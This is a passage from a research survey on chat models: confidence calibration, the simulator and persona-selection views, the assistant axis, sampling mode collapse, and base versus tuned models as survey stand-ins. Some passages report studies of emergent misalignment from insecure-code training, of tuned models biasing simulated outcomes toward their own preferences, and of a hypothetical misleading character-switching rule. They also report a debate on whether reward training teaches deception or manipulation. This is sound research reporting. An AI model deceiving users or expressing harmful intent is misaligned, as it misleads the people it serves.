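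This reward doesn't always produce informative percentages. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidences still cluster on a few values shared by correct and incorrect answers. Rescaling can't separate a correct answer from an incorrect one if both have the same stated confidence. The paper instead trains the relative probability of two reserved tokens to serve as the confidence, which avoids sampling a percentage as text.

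*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same clustering in models trained with calibration rewards. Their first-attempt success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but their average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. Results improved when researchers first used SFT to teach the model confidence values based partly on how often its own sampled answers to each question were right.

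## Is a chat model still a simulator playing one character?

A chat model can write in the voices of many different people, but by default it answers as one character, a helpful AI assistant. Several researchers therefore think that post-training leaves the simulator in place and mainly selects which character it plays. This view explains much of how chat models behave, but post-training also changes some predictions in text that isn't meant to be the assistant's.

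### From many characters to one

When *Simulators* appeared, shortly before ChatGPT, safety researchers had mostly imagined advanced AI as an agent that pursues a goal, an oracle that answers questions truthfully or a genie that carries out commands. Janus argued that a base model can imitate all three but is none of them. It can predict what a character will do without sharing the character's goals.

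The essay's strict definition of a simulator requires training with a proper scoring rule, such as log loss. Supervised fine-tuning meets this requirement but reinforcement learning doesn't, so the definition excludes most chat models.

After ChatGPT came out, the blogger Scott Alexander popularised a broader view, arguing that a language model can only simulate. If developers penalise it for simulating bad characters, it starts to simulate good ones, until it nearly always plays a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. In his account, when ChatGPT calls itself a language model, it produces that sentence the same way it would produce a line for Darth Vader, although the sentence is true. In a later comment, janus also described an RLHF-tuned model as a simulator with "an induced bias".

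### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) name the idea and collect evidence for it. They propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is new, and they are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour it explains.

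The idea lets us predict how a training example will change a model by asking what sort of character would have given that answer. Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely than average to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more likely. Training on the same code did not cause this broader change when the prompts asked for insecure code. A cooperative assistant would write bad code on request, so doing so isn't evidence of malice.

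A stricter version of the idea treats all fine-tuning as a Bayesian update on who is writing. In this version, each training answer raises the probability of the authors who might have written it, and the tuned model predicts text from the revised mix of authors. Base models can be good at guessing who wrote a text. When janus gave GPT-4's base model an online comment by Gwern Branwen and asked for the author, it gave his name a probability of about 92%. For a comment by another researcher, Beth Barnes, it gave her name only about 6%.

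Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of the simulator view too strong. Most of the internal features researchers find in tuned models also exist in base models, but a few are new, such as those for refusing requests. In one study, less than 1% of the features were new. That figure doesn't measure how much the new features affect the output, since a single refusal feature could change thousands of answers.

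They also describe a range of views on how much of the model's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one end, the network is like an operating system with no goals of its own, and any goal-directed behavior comes from the characters it simulates. At the other end, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Between these views, the network might have learned a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the model's answer is misleading even though neither character lies, and studying the Assistant's personality wouldn't reveal the switching rule.

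### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, three tuned models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They also collected default answers, which each model gave as itself. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the default answers. They call the resulting direction in the space of activations the assistant axis.

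In all three models, the roles differed most along nearly the same direction, which ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and other professionals. The default Assistant was close to the professional end, within 3% of the full range. On the next nine directions of variation, it was well away from either end.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the models' activations as they generated text, a technique called steering. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more willing to claim another identity, and when the steering was strong, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

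The axis partly predates post-training. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the answers written by the tuned version and found almost the same main directions of variation as in the tuned model. This shows only that the base model can tell the roles apart, since the tuned model had written the text. Lu and colleagues got better evidence by steering two base models along the axis taken from their tuned versions and having them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions describing therapists and consultants and fewer describing people with a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human professionals from the pretraining data, with post-training adding that it is an AI.

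The default character isn't very stable. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own consciousness.

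The content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. The drift therefore seems to come mostly from what users say rather than from a gradual loss of character. Other language models played the users in these conversations, so real users might have a different effect. The axis also misses most of the variation in the model's activations during ordinary chats, since all the directions that separate the roles together explain only 19% to 34% of it.

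### What happens outside the Assistant's turn?

If post-training only selected a character, a tuned model should still predict text like a base model wherever that character isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues say they usually see this. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook file and continued with the file's metadata instead of writing a poem.

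Similar lapses can happen within a chat. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a common placeholder in code. The model replied with the rest of a Python script.

In what janus calls "base model mode", a user prompts a tuned model to produce this kind of text on purpose. According to janus, tuned models such as Claude can behave much like base models again if the prompt sets up a text to continue. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script that sent such prompts to another copy of itself, and janus vouched for the results. This informal evidence from an experienced user suggests that tuned models can still continue documents, but janus doesn't compare the model's probabilities with those of its base model.

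A chat model's text can look like a base model's even when the probabilities behind it have changed. As we saw earlier, Llama 2 7B Chat had about 40% higher perplexity on ordinary documents than its base model. A reader wouldn't notice that kind of difference from a few samples.

A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues shows a more specific change. They wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant solving a dice probability problem, which the model tends to choose when it can, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the more acceptable task appeared across 50 variations of the message, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The base model typically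 gave each side a probability of about 50%.

The user was speaking and the coin was fair, so a good simulator should have given the same answer as the base model. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. The network might also have acquired preferences of its own. All three explanations fit the result, so we can't tell from it which is right. But whichever is right, when a tuned model is used to simulate events, the outcomes may be biased towards those the Assistant would prefer.

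### An impression of an impression

Researchers who simulate people with a chat model usually tell it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Republican voter. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emulate or Estimate?* that the result may be "second-order simulation", in which the model simulates the Assistant, which then plays the voter. The answers would then reflect what a helpful AI thinks a Republican would say. A base model has no fixed character in between, so it may draw more directly on what Republicans have written.

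Lu and colleagues saw some models play a role half-heartedly. When they told Qwen 3 32B to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it somewhat away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. For this test they chose roles that models usually adopt while still calling themselves an AI, so the example doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Even a model that stays in character might be giving the Assistant's impression of that character.

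The simpler explanation is that post-training sharpens the model's probabilities, whoever is speaking. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that tuned models made the differences between demographic groups about twice as large as they really are, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. They describe the exaggeration as consistent with stereotyping, which second-order simulation would explain. But sharpening can also exaggerate differences, as we can see by applying a temperature of 0.5 to two pairs of groups:

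| Share answering A in each group | Difference | Shares after sharpening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 69% and 31% | 0.38 |
| 90% and 70% | 0.20 | 99% and 84% | 0.14 |

With this kind of sharpening, the difference between the groups almost doubles when they have opposite majorities, but shrinks when most people in both groups choose A. We therefore can't use average exaggeration to determine whether the model simulates the groups directly or through an Assistant character. Looking only at questions on which the groups share a large majority would be more informative. If a tuned model exaggerates the difference there too, this kind of sharpening can't be the reason. Sharpening also can't change which answer is most common within a group. If most Republicans choose A and the base model reproduces this, but the Republicans simulated by the tuned model mostly choose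 B because B fits a stereotype, a loss of entropy alone can't explain the change.

Grief-Albert and colleagues propose testing at which training stage the variety disappears, and whether answers for different groups pass through shared internal representations. A more direct experiment would use the assistant axis. Researchers could have a tuned model answer a survey as various people, then raise the entropy of its answers to the base model's level, once by increasing the temperature and once by steering the model away from the Assistant. If the Assistant is the bottleneck, steering should bring the answers closer to those of real people than increasing the temperature does, whereas steering should have no advantage if the model has only lost entropy. They would also need to steer in random directions, because any disturbance to the network might make its answers more varied.

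### Are the outputs still predictions?

Some critics reject the simulator description for tuned models altogether. They argue that after preference tuning, a high probability means that a token would make a good answer, not that a writer would be likely to use it. In their view, the model's outputs no longer predict any text, and we should think of the model as an agent that chooses its words for their effect.

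The RLHF formula partly supports this view. As β, the weight of the KL penalty, gets smaller, it makes less sense to call the ideal tuned model's output a prediction. *Simulators* itself says that a prediction needs a true distribution to compare it with. In SFT, the example answers provide one, so a model trained only with SFT still predicts something. After heavy reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities may not usefully describe any collection of texts, real or hypothetical.

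Reinforcement learning doesn't have to create an agent separate from the characters. Marks and colleagues accept that it can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human examples. But they expect chat models to reuse their existing personas because this is an easier way to earn the reward. They didn't measure whether the persona selection model became a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but their impression is that it didn't. They think it could become much less useful as post-training grows.

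Other sceptics say that calling a model a "simulator" adds little to saying that it "predicts the next token of its training data". They would rather ask what the data contain than talk about simulating the world. Defenders reply that the word corrected two common mistakes, treating a base model as a single agent with goals and dismissing it as a parrot with no understanding. Even janus has said that *Simulators* "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things". The persona selection model is easier to defend because it predicts something specific. The same insecure code affects a model differently depending on whether the user asked for it, and a description of the code alone wouldn't lead us to expect that.

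### Is a model that predicts the world safer?

Researchers also disagree about whether losing the base model's predictions makes AI more dangerous. They debated this in the comments on a post by Christiano about the impact of RLHF research, where one commenter preferred to get useful work from a base model through careful prompts. The commenter reasoned that a base model's outputs are weighted by how likely things are in the real world, so it should mostly produce familiar kinds of text and behaviour. The commenter argued that RLHF removes this protection and has side effects that are hard to foresee. For example, a model trained to write politer conversations has to predict a world like ours in which people are politer, and many other things about that world might change too.

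Another commenter replied that the loss of entropy is real but intended, and doubted that predicting web text is a good way to get things done. To get very capable work from a base model, developers would have to write prompts such as "a future superintelligent AI wrote this text", which seemed to the commenter more dangerous than training a model to imitate careful human demonstrators. The commenter attributed most of the changes to SFT, and saw no clear safety property that a model loses when it predicts demonstrators instead of the internet. The commenter did accept the risk that RLHF may teach a model to produce whatever people rate highly, including text that manipulates them.

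A third participant offered a different reason to prefer pure prediction. A base model may write a deceptive character, but training on log loss does not reward the network for hiding what it is doing. A network trained for reward might learn to deceive to earn that reward. The critic asked what practical difference this would make, since both models could produce the same harmful text, and said the argument seemed to treat the model as a person.

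Some of the evidence in this dispute is uncertain because researchers don't always know which models count as base models. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models tended to agree with the user's views even before RLHF, which suggests that pretraining alone can cause this. But janus pointed out that Anthropic may already have trained the "zero steps of RLHF" model to imitate a polite assistant. The paper calls it a pretrained model, so janus left the question open. If the model had received that training, much of the agreement might come from the assistant character rather than from web text.

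## Can a tuned model describe a distribution it cannot sample from?

A tuned model can often state how a group's answers are distributed, even when its own repeated answers are nearly all the same. Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In emulation, a model answers as one individual at a time and the researcher tallies the answers. In estimation, the model states the share of people who would give each answer. In their tests, base models were better at emulation and tuned models were usually better at estimation.

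### Random answers from GPT-4o

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a tuned OpenAI model, 200 separate times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of cases, and 85 of the 100 numbers never appeared. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of cases.

Stating the probabilities in the prompt didn't make GPT-4o follow them. When asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 requests. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The percentages affected only which option it always gave. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o always answered 1, so it avoided the excluded numbers but never gave 5.

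A higher temperature can't fix this. In the 70/30 test, the log probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so A was about 2.5 million times as likely as B. A temperature of T divides that gap by T. A 70/30 split has a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be

T = 14.75 / 0.85 ≈ 17

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which B would still appear only about once in 1,600 answers. A temperature of 17 would also make thousands of unrelated tokens likely, so most replies would probably be neither A nor B. No single temperature would work for every target. Only an infinite temperature could turn an unequal pair into an even split, but it would make the forbidden numbers 2, 3 and 4 as likely as 1 and 5.

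### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues then tried ten kinds of prompt on the five targets they had used to compare base and tuned models. Always giving the most likely answer scores 0.54 on these targets.

| What the prompt contained | Average TVD |
|---|---|
| A plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| A report of the model's earlier errors | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
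| A description of the errors in the third person | 0.50 |
| A warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Steps for imagining a random draw | 0.43 |
| An explicit sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| A request for a list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| A request for the probabilities | 0.03 |

The first eight prompts, which called for one answer per request, all failed. The sampling algorithm prompt shows why careful reasoning wasn't enough. GPT-4o had to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and, for the 70/30 target, answer A if the number was below 0.7. It applied this rule correctly every time, but its "random" numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

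The lists had the right proportions, but their items weren't independent draws. Lists from separate requests had almost the same order, and the coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. A researcher who took only the first item from each list would therefore get nearly the same answer every time. When Jang and colleagues asked for a "list" of one answer, the original failure returned.

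*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models can generate random numbers fairly well by running code or by working through the steps of a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting value into a random-looking sequence. But the model must keep track of the generator's state between requests, and code that reuses the same starting value will produce the same numbers each time. Asking the model for probabilities and making the random draws in ordinary software is simpler.

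### Newer models

Some newer models spread their answers more widely. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 produced 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of requests. On the 70/30 target, it gave its more common answer 77% of the time. It did worse on a target of 50%, 30% and 20%, where it gave one answer in about 95% of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, answered 47 in all 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of them. Lists of 20 stayed close to the target for all five additional models that Jang and colleagues tested, with no TVD above 0.05.

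In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard distributions. They drew 1,000 numbers from each model in separate requests and checked statistically whether the numbers could have come from the target distribution. Ten models failed on every distribution. When asked for all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%.

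This standard is much stricter than requiring a low TVD. With a 70/30 target and 1,000 draws, a model that answers A 740 times fails, although its TVD is only 0.04. Zhao and colleagues also used harder distributions than Jang and colleagues did, and found that accuracy fell as the number of draws increased. Success with short lists therefore doesn't mean that a model can write out a long random sample.

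### Estimating real opinions

The prompt already contained the distribution, so the low errors for lists and stated probabilities are less impressive than they seem. A model that reads "A 70%, B 30%" and returns the same figures in another format is close to copying. Base Llama 3.1 8B also did this fairly well, with a TVD of at most 0.17 when it wrote lists for the five targets. A better test is to ask for a distribution that the prompt doesn't give, such as the results of a real survey.

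In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) ran such a test before Jang and colleagues did. They asked tuned models about political opinions, values in different countries and interest in books, usually for a particular group such as Democrats. They had the model state percentages or write a sequence of 30 simulated answers, or they took the distribution from the probabilities of the answer tokens. The table shows the average TVD from the real answers. A uniform guess scored 0.363 on the same questions.

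| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

Stated percentages were the most accurate for every model, while unadjusted token probabilities did worse than a uniform guess. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Part of this gap may come from the short sequences, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would have an average TVD of 0.115.

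Adjusting the temperature (last column) halved GPT-4's error, so sharpening caused much of that error. The adjustment barely helped Llama 3, but a very high temperature would have lowered its error to 0.363, the same as the uniform guess. The researchers therefore did not use the best temperature for these questions.

Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate the answers on two of the three sets of questions. Their average TVD was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. Few social scientists would accept guesses about other people as survey results, and the researchers don't find the comparison reassuring, because people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think.

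Jang and colleagues compared estimation and emulation on 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, each with five ordered answers. For emulation, they wrote 100 descriptions of people, each giving race, sex, age, education, income and party. GPT-4o answered every question once as each person. For estimation, they asked the model once per question what percentage of the whole population would choose each answer.

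The average total variation distance from the Pew results was 0.46 for emulation and 0.22 for estimation. When the researchers repeated some of the emulation requests 50 times each, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs.

Six facts about a person don't determine their opinions, so people who share all six can disagree. A model that always gives the same answer for the same six facts misses this disagreement, even if its answers differ between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 70% of another group of the same size choose A. If the model always gives each group's most common answer, A gets 100% of the simulated answers instead of 65%, even though the model has identified both majorities correctly.

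To check whether they had chosen the wrong people, Jang and colleagues replaced the 100 descriptions with ones based on the respondents to each question, but the TVD was no better, at 0.48. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o estimated worst, estimation had a TVD of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for emulation. Three smaller tuned models also estimated more accurately than they emulated.

These results don't show whether the model can estimate opinions that nobody has measured. Pew publishes its results, so some of the percentages may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Jang and colleagues warn that estimates may be worse for populations outside the training data, and that researchers can't check them without real answers. The Pew experiment also included no base models, so it can't show whether a researcher should use one for emulation.

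### Base models as emulators

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 Pew questions about economics, each with four answers. They tested the models under seven conditions: the general population, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

For emulation, the researchers generated 100 free-text answers per question and condition. Base models continued an interview in which the participant had already named the relevant trait, while the researchers instructed tuned models to answer as a person with that trait. Another language model then matched each answer to one of the survey's four options. For estimation, both kinds of model had to give percentages. The table shows the average TVD from the survey results.

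| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model emulated better than its tuned version in all 21 combinations of model pair and condition. Tuning lowered the TVD for estimation in only 14 of the 21, and it made OLMo 3 7B slightly worse on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error of all, averaging 0.142 for estimation, but Anthropic hasn't released its base version, so we can't tell how much tuning contributed.

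A model can beat the tuned models and still emulate poorly. A uniform guess had an average TVD of 0.271, about the same as the base models' average. The base models beat it in only 11 of 21 comparisons, and the tuned models lost to it in all 21. All three base models beat the uniform guess for Democrats and very liberal people but lost to it for Republicans and very conservative people. This is partly because conservative groups spread their answers more evenly, which makes a uniform guess harder to beat.

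The base models did much better on Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "very good" on a scale that continues with "good", "fair" and "poor". A model that always predicts "good" and one that always predicts "poor" both have a TVD of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3, the number of steps between each prediction and "very good". On this measure, the base models beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons. Many of their wrong answers were therefore close to the right ones, which may be enough for a study of average attitudes but not for a study of how many people hold an extreme view.

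Random sampling accounts for a small part of the emulation error. Even 100 perfect draws from four equally likely answers would have an average TVD of about 0.07 from the true distribution. Stated percentages have no sampling error. Some of the narrow losses to the uniform guess might disappear with more draws.

As we saw earlier, the base models shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. The base models also ranked the differences more accurately. Their rank correlations with the real differences were 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models.

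The 70% figure may overstate how much of the real differences between groups the base models preserved, because sampling noise makes two groups look different even when the model treats them identically. For example, two samples of 100 drawn from the same four equally likely answers differ by a TVD of about 0.10 on average.

The researchers ran the tuned models' emulation at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Even so, the tuned models' answers to the same question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were, measured by shared two-word sequences. The two kinds of model received different prompts, which might explain some of the gap. The researchers also discarded answers they couldn't match to an option, including 13% to 21% of the base models' answers. But a second test with Qwen3 models, which used the probability of the first answer token, also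 favoured the base models at every size.

### Turning estimates back into individual answers

Some studies need simulated individuals rather than population totals. A researcher can still ask a tuned model for the probability that a particular person would give each answer, then use ordinary software to sample one answer from those probabilities. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested the first step as one of eight ways to get multiple-choice answers from tuned models, using 32 million simulated responses to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Asking for probabilities and averaging them gave the best match to the distribution of answers within groups, but making the model choose one option was generally better for predicting each individual's answer.

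Random draws restore variety, but they can lose the links between one person's answers. Suppose that half of a group supports both higher taxes and higher spending, and the other half supports neither. Estimates of 50% for each question would be correct, but if software draws the two answers separately, about a quarter of the simulated people will support higher spending without higher taxes, which nobody in the group does. To avoid this, the researcher would have to include each simulated person's earlier answers in the next request.

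Free text is harder, because no one can list every possible reply. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their theory of typicality bias, the user asks the model for several responses with a probability for each. A collapsed model asked for one joke about coffee will give its most likely joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the model is asked for a distribution of jokes, its most likely reply is a distribution, which can be close to the one it learned in pretraining.

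The Verbalized Sampling paper tests a method that asks a model for several responses with their probabilities. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for US states this way, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12). For poems from Tülu 3 70B after DPO, ordinary requests kept 24% of the base model's variety, and Verbalized Sampling kept 67%. In creative writing, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the method as smaller ones did.

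The variety may come from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models to list many answers to simple questions, with or without probabilities. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities raised the share of possible answers that Llama 8B found from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. Jang and colleagues similarly found that lists and stated probabilities worked equally well on their artificial targets. A plain list may be enough for variety, but a simulation also requires knowing how common each answer is.

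Zhang and colleagues tested their method on human behaviour using conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. A model played the potential donor. At each turn it proposed several replies, and software drew one. This produced donations closer to those of real participants than ordinary prompting did. With this method, GPT-4.1 matched a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on real donors' replies, though the simulated donors still used more complex language than real ones.

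## How well do base and tuned models stand in for people in surveys, experiments and conversations?

Language models reproduce some broad patterns in human behaviour, such as which groups favour a policy or which promotion sells more of a product. They are less reliable at estimating how much people vary and how large an effect is. Large tuned models usually estimate a population's answers better than their base models do, but base models seem to be the better starting point for imitating how people write in conversation. Some of the differences between base and tuned models depend on how researchers get answers from them.

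### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3, then a base model, first-person descriptions of American survey respondents and had it continue the text with an answer. The descriptions correct for the mix of people who wrote the training data. Suppose 70% of the political text a model has read comes from Democrats, and the model gives a Democratic candidate 90% of the vote among Democrats and 10% among Republicans. Without descriptions, it might predict 66%. If half the descriptions are of Democrats and half of Republicans, as in an evenly divided electorate, it predicts 50%.

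A model can stand in for people only if its answers match those each kind of person would give. Argyle and colleagues called this algorithmic fidelity and reported compelling evidence for it in GPT-3's answers about American politics.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used OpinionQA, a set of questions drawn from public opinion polls, to compare models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans on subjects from abortion to automation. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, and the models represented some groups poorly, including widowed people and those aged 65 or over. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

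Later results with silicon samples are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which simulated and real country averages were uncorrelated (−0.03). Naming the country in the prompt raised the median correlation to 0.52. The paper also cites a study of 57 product surveys by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive. Models generated written answers about how likely a person was to buy personal-care products, and software turned each answer into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. The simulated ratings ranked the products about 90% as reliably as people's repeated ratings did.

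### SimBench

*SimBench* makes such results easier to compare by scoring 45 models on 20 datasets in the same way. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. There are 7,167 questions about the whole population behind a dataset and 6,343 about specific groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. For each question, a model predicts the share of people who chose each option. The basic score is

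S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's prediction and U is a uniform guess. If people split 70/30, a prediction of 60/40 has half the uniform guess's TVD and scores 50, while a prediction of 99/1 scores −45. If people split evenly, the uniform guess is exactly right, so the formula would divide by zero. To avoid this, *SimBench* divides by the uniform guess's average TVD over the whole dataset.

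Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the top score, 40.80 out of 100. Its average total variation distance (TVD) was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform guess. Most models scored below 20. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and newer models may do better.

Among models with published scores for both the base and tuned versions, tuning raised the scores of all six with at least 14 billion parameters and lowered the scores of all five with 8 billion or fewer. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 1.2 to 16.6, while Qwen2.5 3B's fell from 8.8 to −12.0.

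More reasoning made little difference in *SimBench*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.46 when it could reason first, slightly lower than without reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 at a higher reasoning effort. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by about 1.4 points, but the same instruction barely affected DeepSeek-V3's. *SimBench* suggests that reasoning may make answers more rational than people's often are.

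The strongest models did best on opinion surveys and worse on choices between gambles and decisions about whom a self-driving car should save. They did very badly, often worse than a uniform guess, on belief in conspiracy theories, Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) and how funny people find jokes. The researchers link these failures to alignment training, which discourages models from expressing such attitudes. This explanation is plausible for conspiracy theories and manipulation, but less so for jokes. All five models compared were tuned, so the results don't show whether their base models would do better.

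Predictions were also worse for specific groups than for the general population. On the same questions, scores were 9.9 points lower for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 lower for political groups and 1.2 lower for men and women. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

### The trade-off between agreement and disagreement

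Tuning improved predictions most on questions where people agree. *SimBench* measures disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly across the options. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with low entropy. The gain shrank steadily as entropy rose and disappeared near 0.8, or about a 76/24 split on a question with two options. On more divided questions, tuning made predictions worse.

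The correlation between disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.942 when questions with similar entropy were grouped and averaged. Averaging hides most of the variation between individual questions, so this figure overstates how well disagreement predicts whether tuning helps on a given question. A separate regression on individual questions explained only 17% of the variation in TVD, even though it also accounted for the dataset and the model.

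*SimBench* also uses mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Tuning lowered the normalised entropy of the models' predictions by an average of 0.11. An entropy increase of 1 was associated with a score 15.6 points higher, so the drop in entropy lowered scores by about 1.74 points. Tuning raised scores by 6.46 points in other ways, for a net gain of 4.72. The researchers think this 6.46-point gain probably comes from better instruction following.

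### Could a flat guess produce the same trade-off?

A uniform guess contains no information about people, but it is more accurate the more they disagree. With four options, its total variation distance (TVD) from people's answers is 0.75 if everyone picks the same one and 0 if they split evenly. A model with nearly flat predictions will therefore score better on divided populations than on united ones. The base models showed this pattern. In the regression, their TVD fell by about 0.25 between complete agreement and an even split, while the tuned models' TVD rose by 0.10.

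On questions about whole populations, the uniform guess had an average TVD of 0.335. The 13 base models with a tuned version averaged about 0.30, and so did the tuned versions. To estimate how much this matters, suppose that every base model made completely flat predictions and every tuned model had a TVD of 0.30 on every question. Tuning would then help on questions where the uniform guess has a TVD above 0.30 and hurt on the rest.

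| Question | People's answers at the crossover | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80/20 | 0.72 |
| Four options | 55/15/15/15 | 0.85 |

*SimBench*'s crossover, near 0.8, lies between these two values. Base models with no information about people could therefore produce the direction of the trade-off and roughly the right crossover. Flat predictions could explain most of the result, but we can't tell from the averages whether they do, because confident predictions that are often wrong can have the same average error as flat ones.

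Base models capture some information about how people answer. The best one, Qwen2.5 72B, had a TVD of 0.268, 20% lower than the uniform guess. In the Pew experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, base models also ranked the differences between demographic groups more accurately than tuned models did, and a uniform guess can't rank groups at all. To test whether base models do better only because their predictions are flatter, researchers could mix each tuned model's predictions with a uniform guess until their average entropy matches the base model's. If the base model still did better on questions that divide people, its flatter predictions wouldn't be the reason.

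How researchers obtained the predictions also matters. They took the base models' predictions from the token probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. When they used token probabilities for the tuned models instead, the scores were much lower, often far below zero, so using them for both kinds of model would probably have made tuning look harmful overall.

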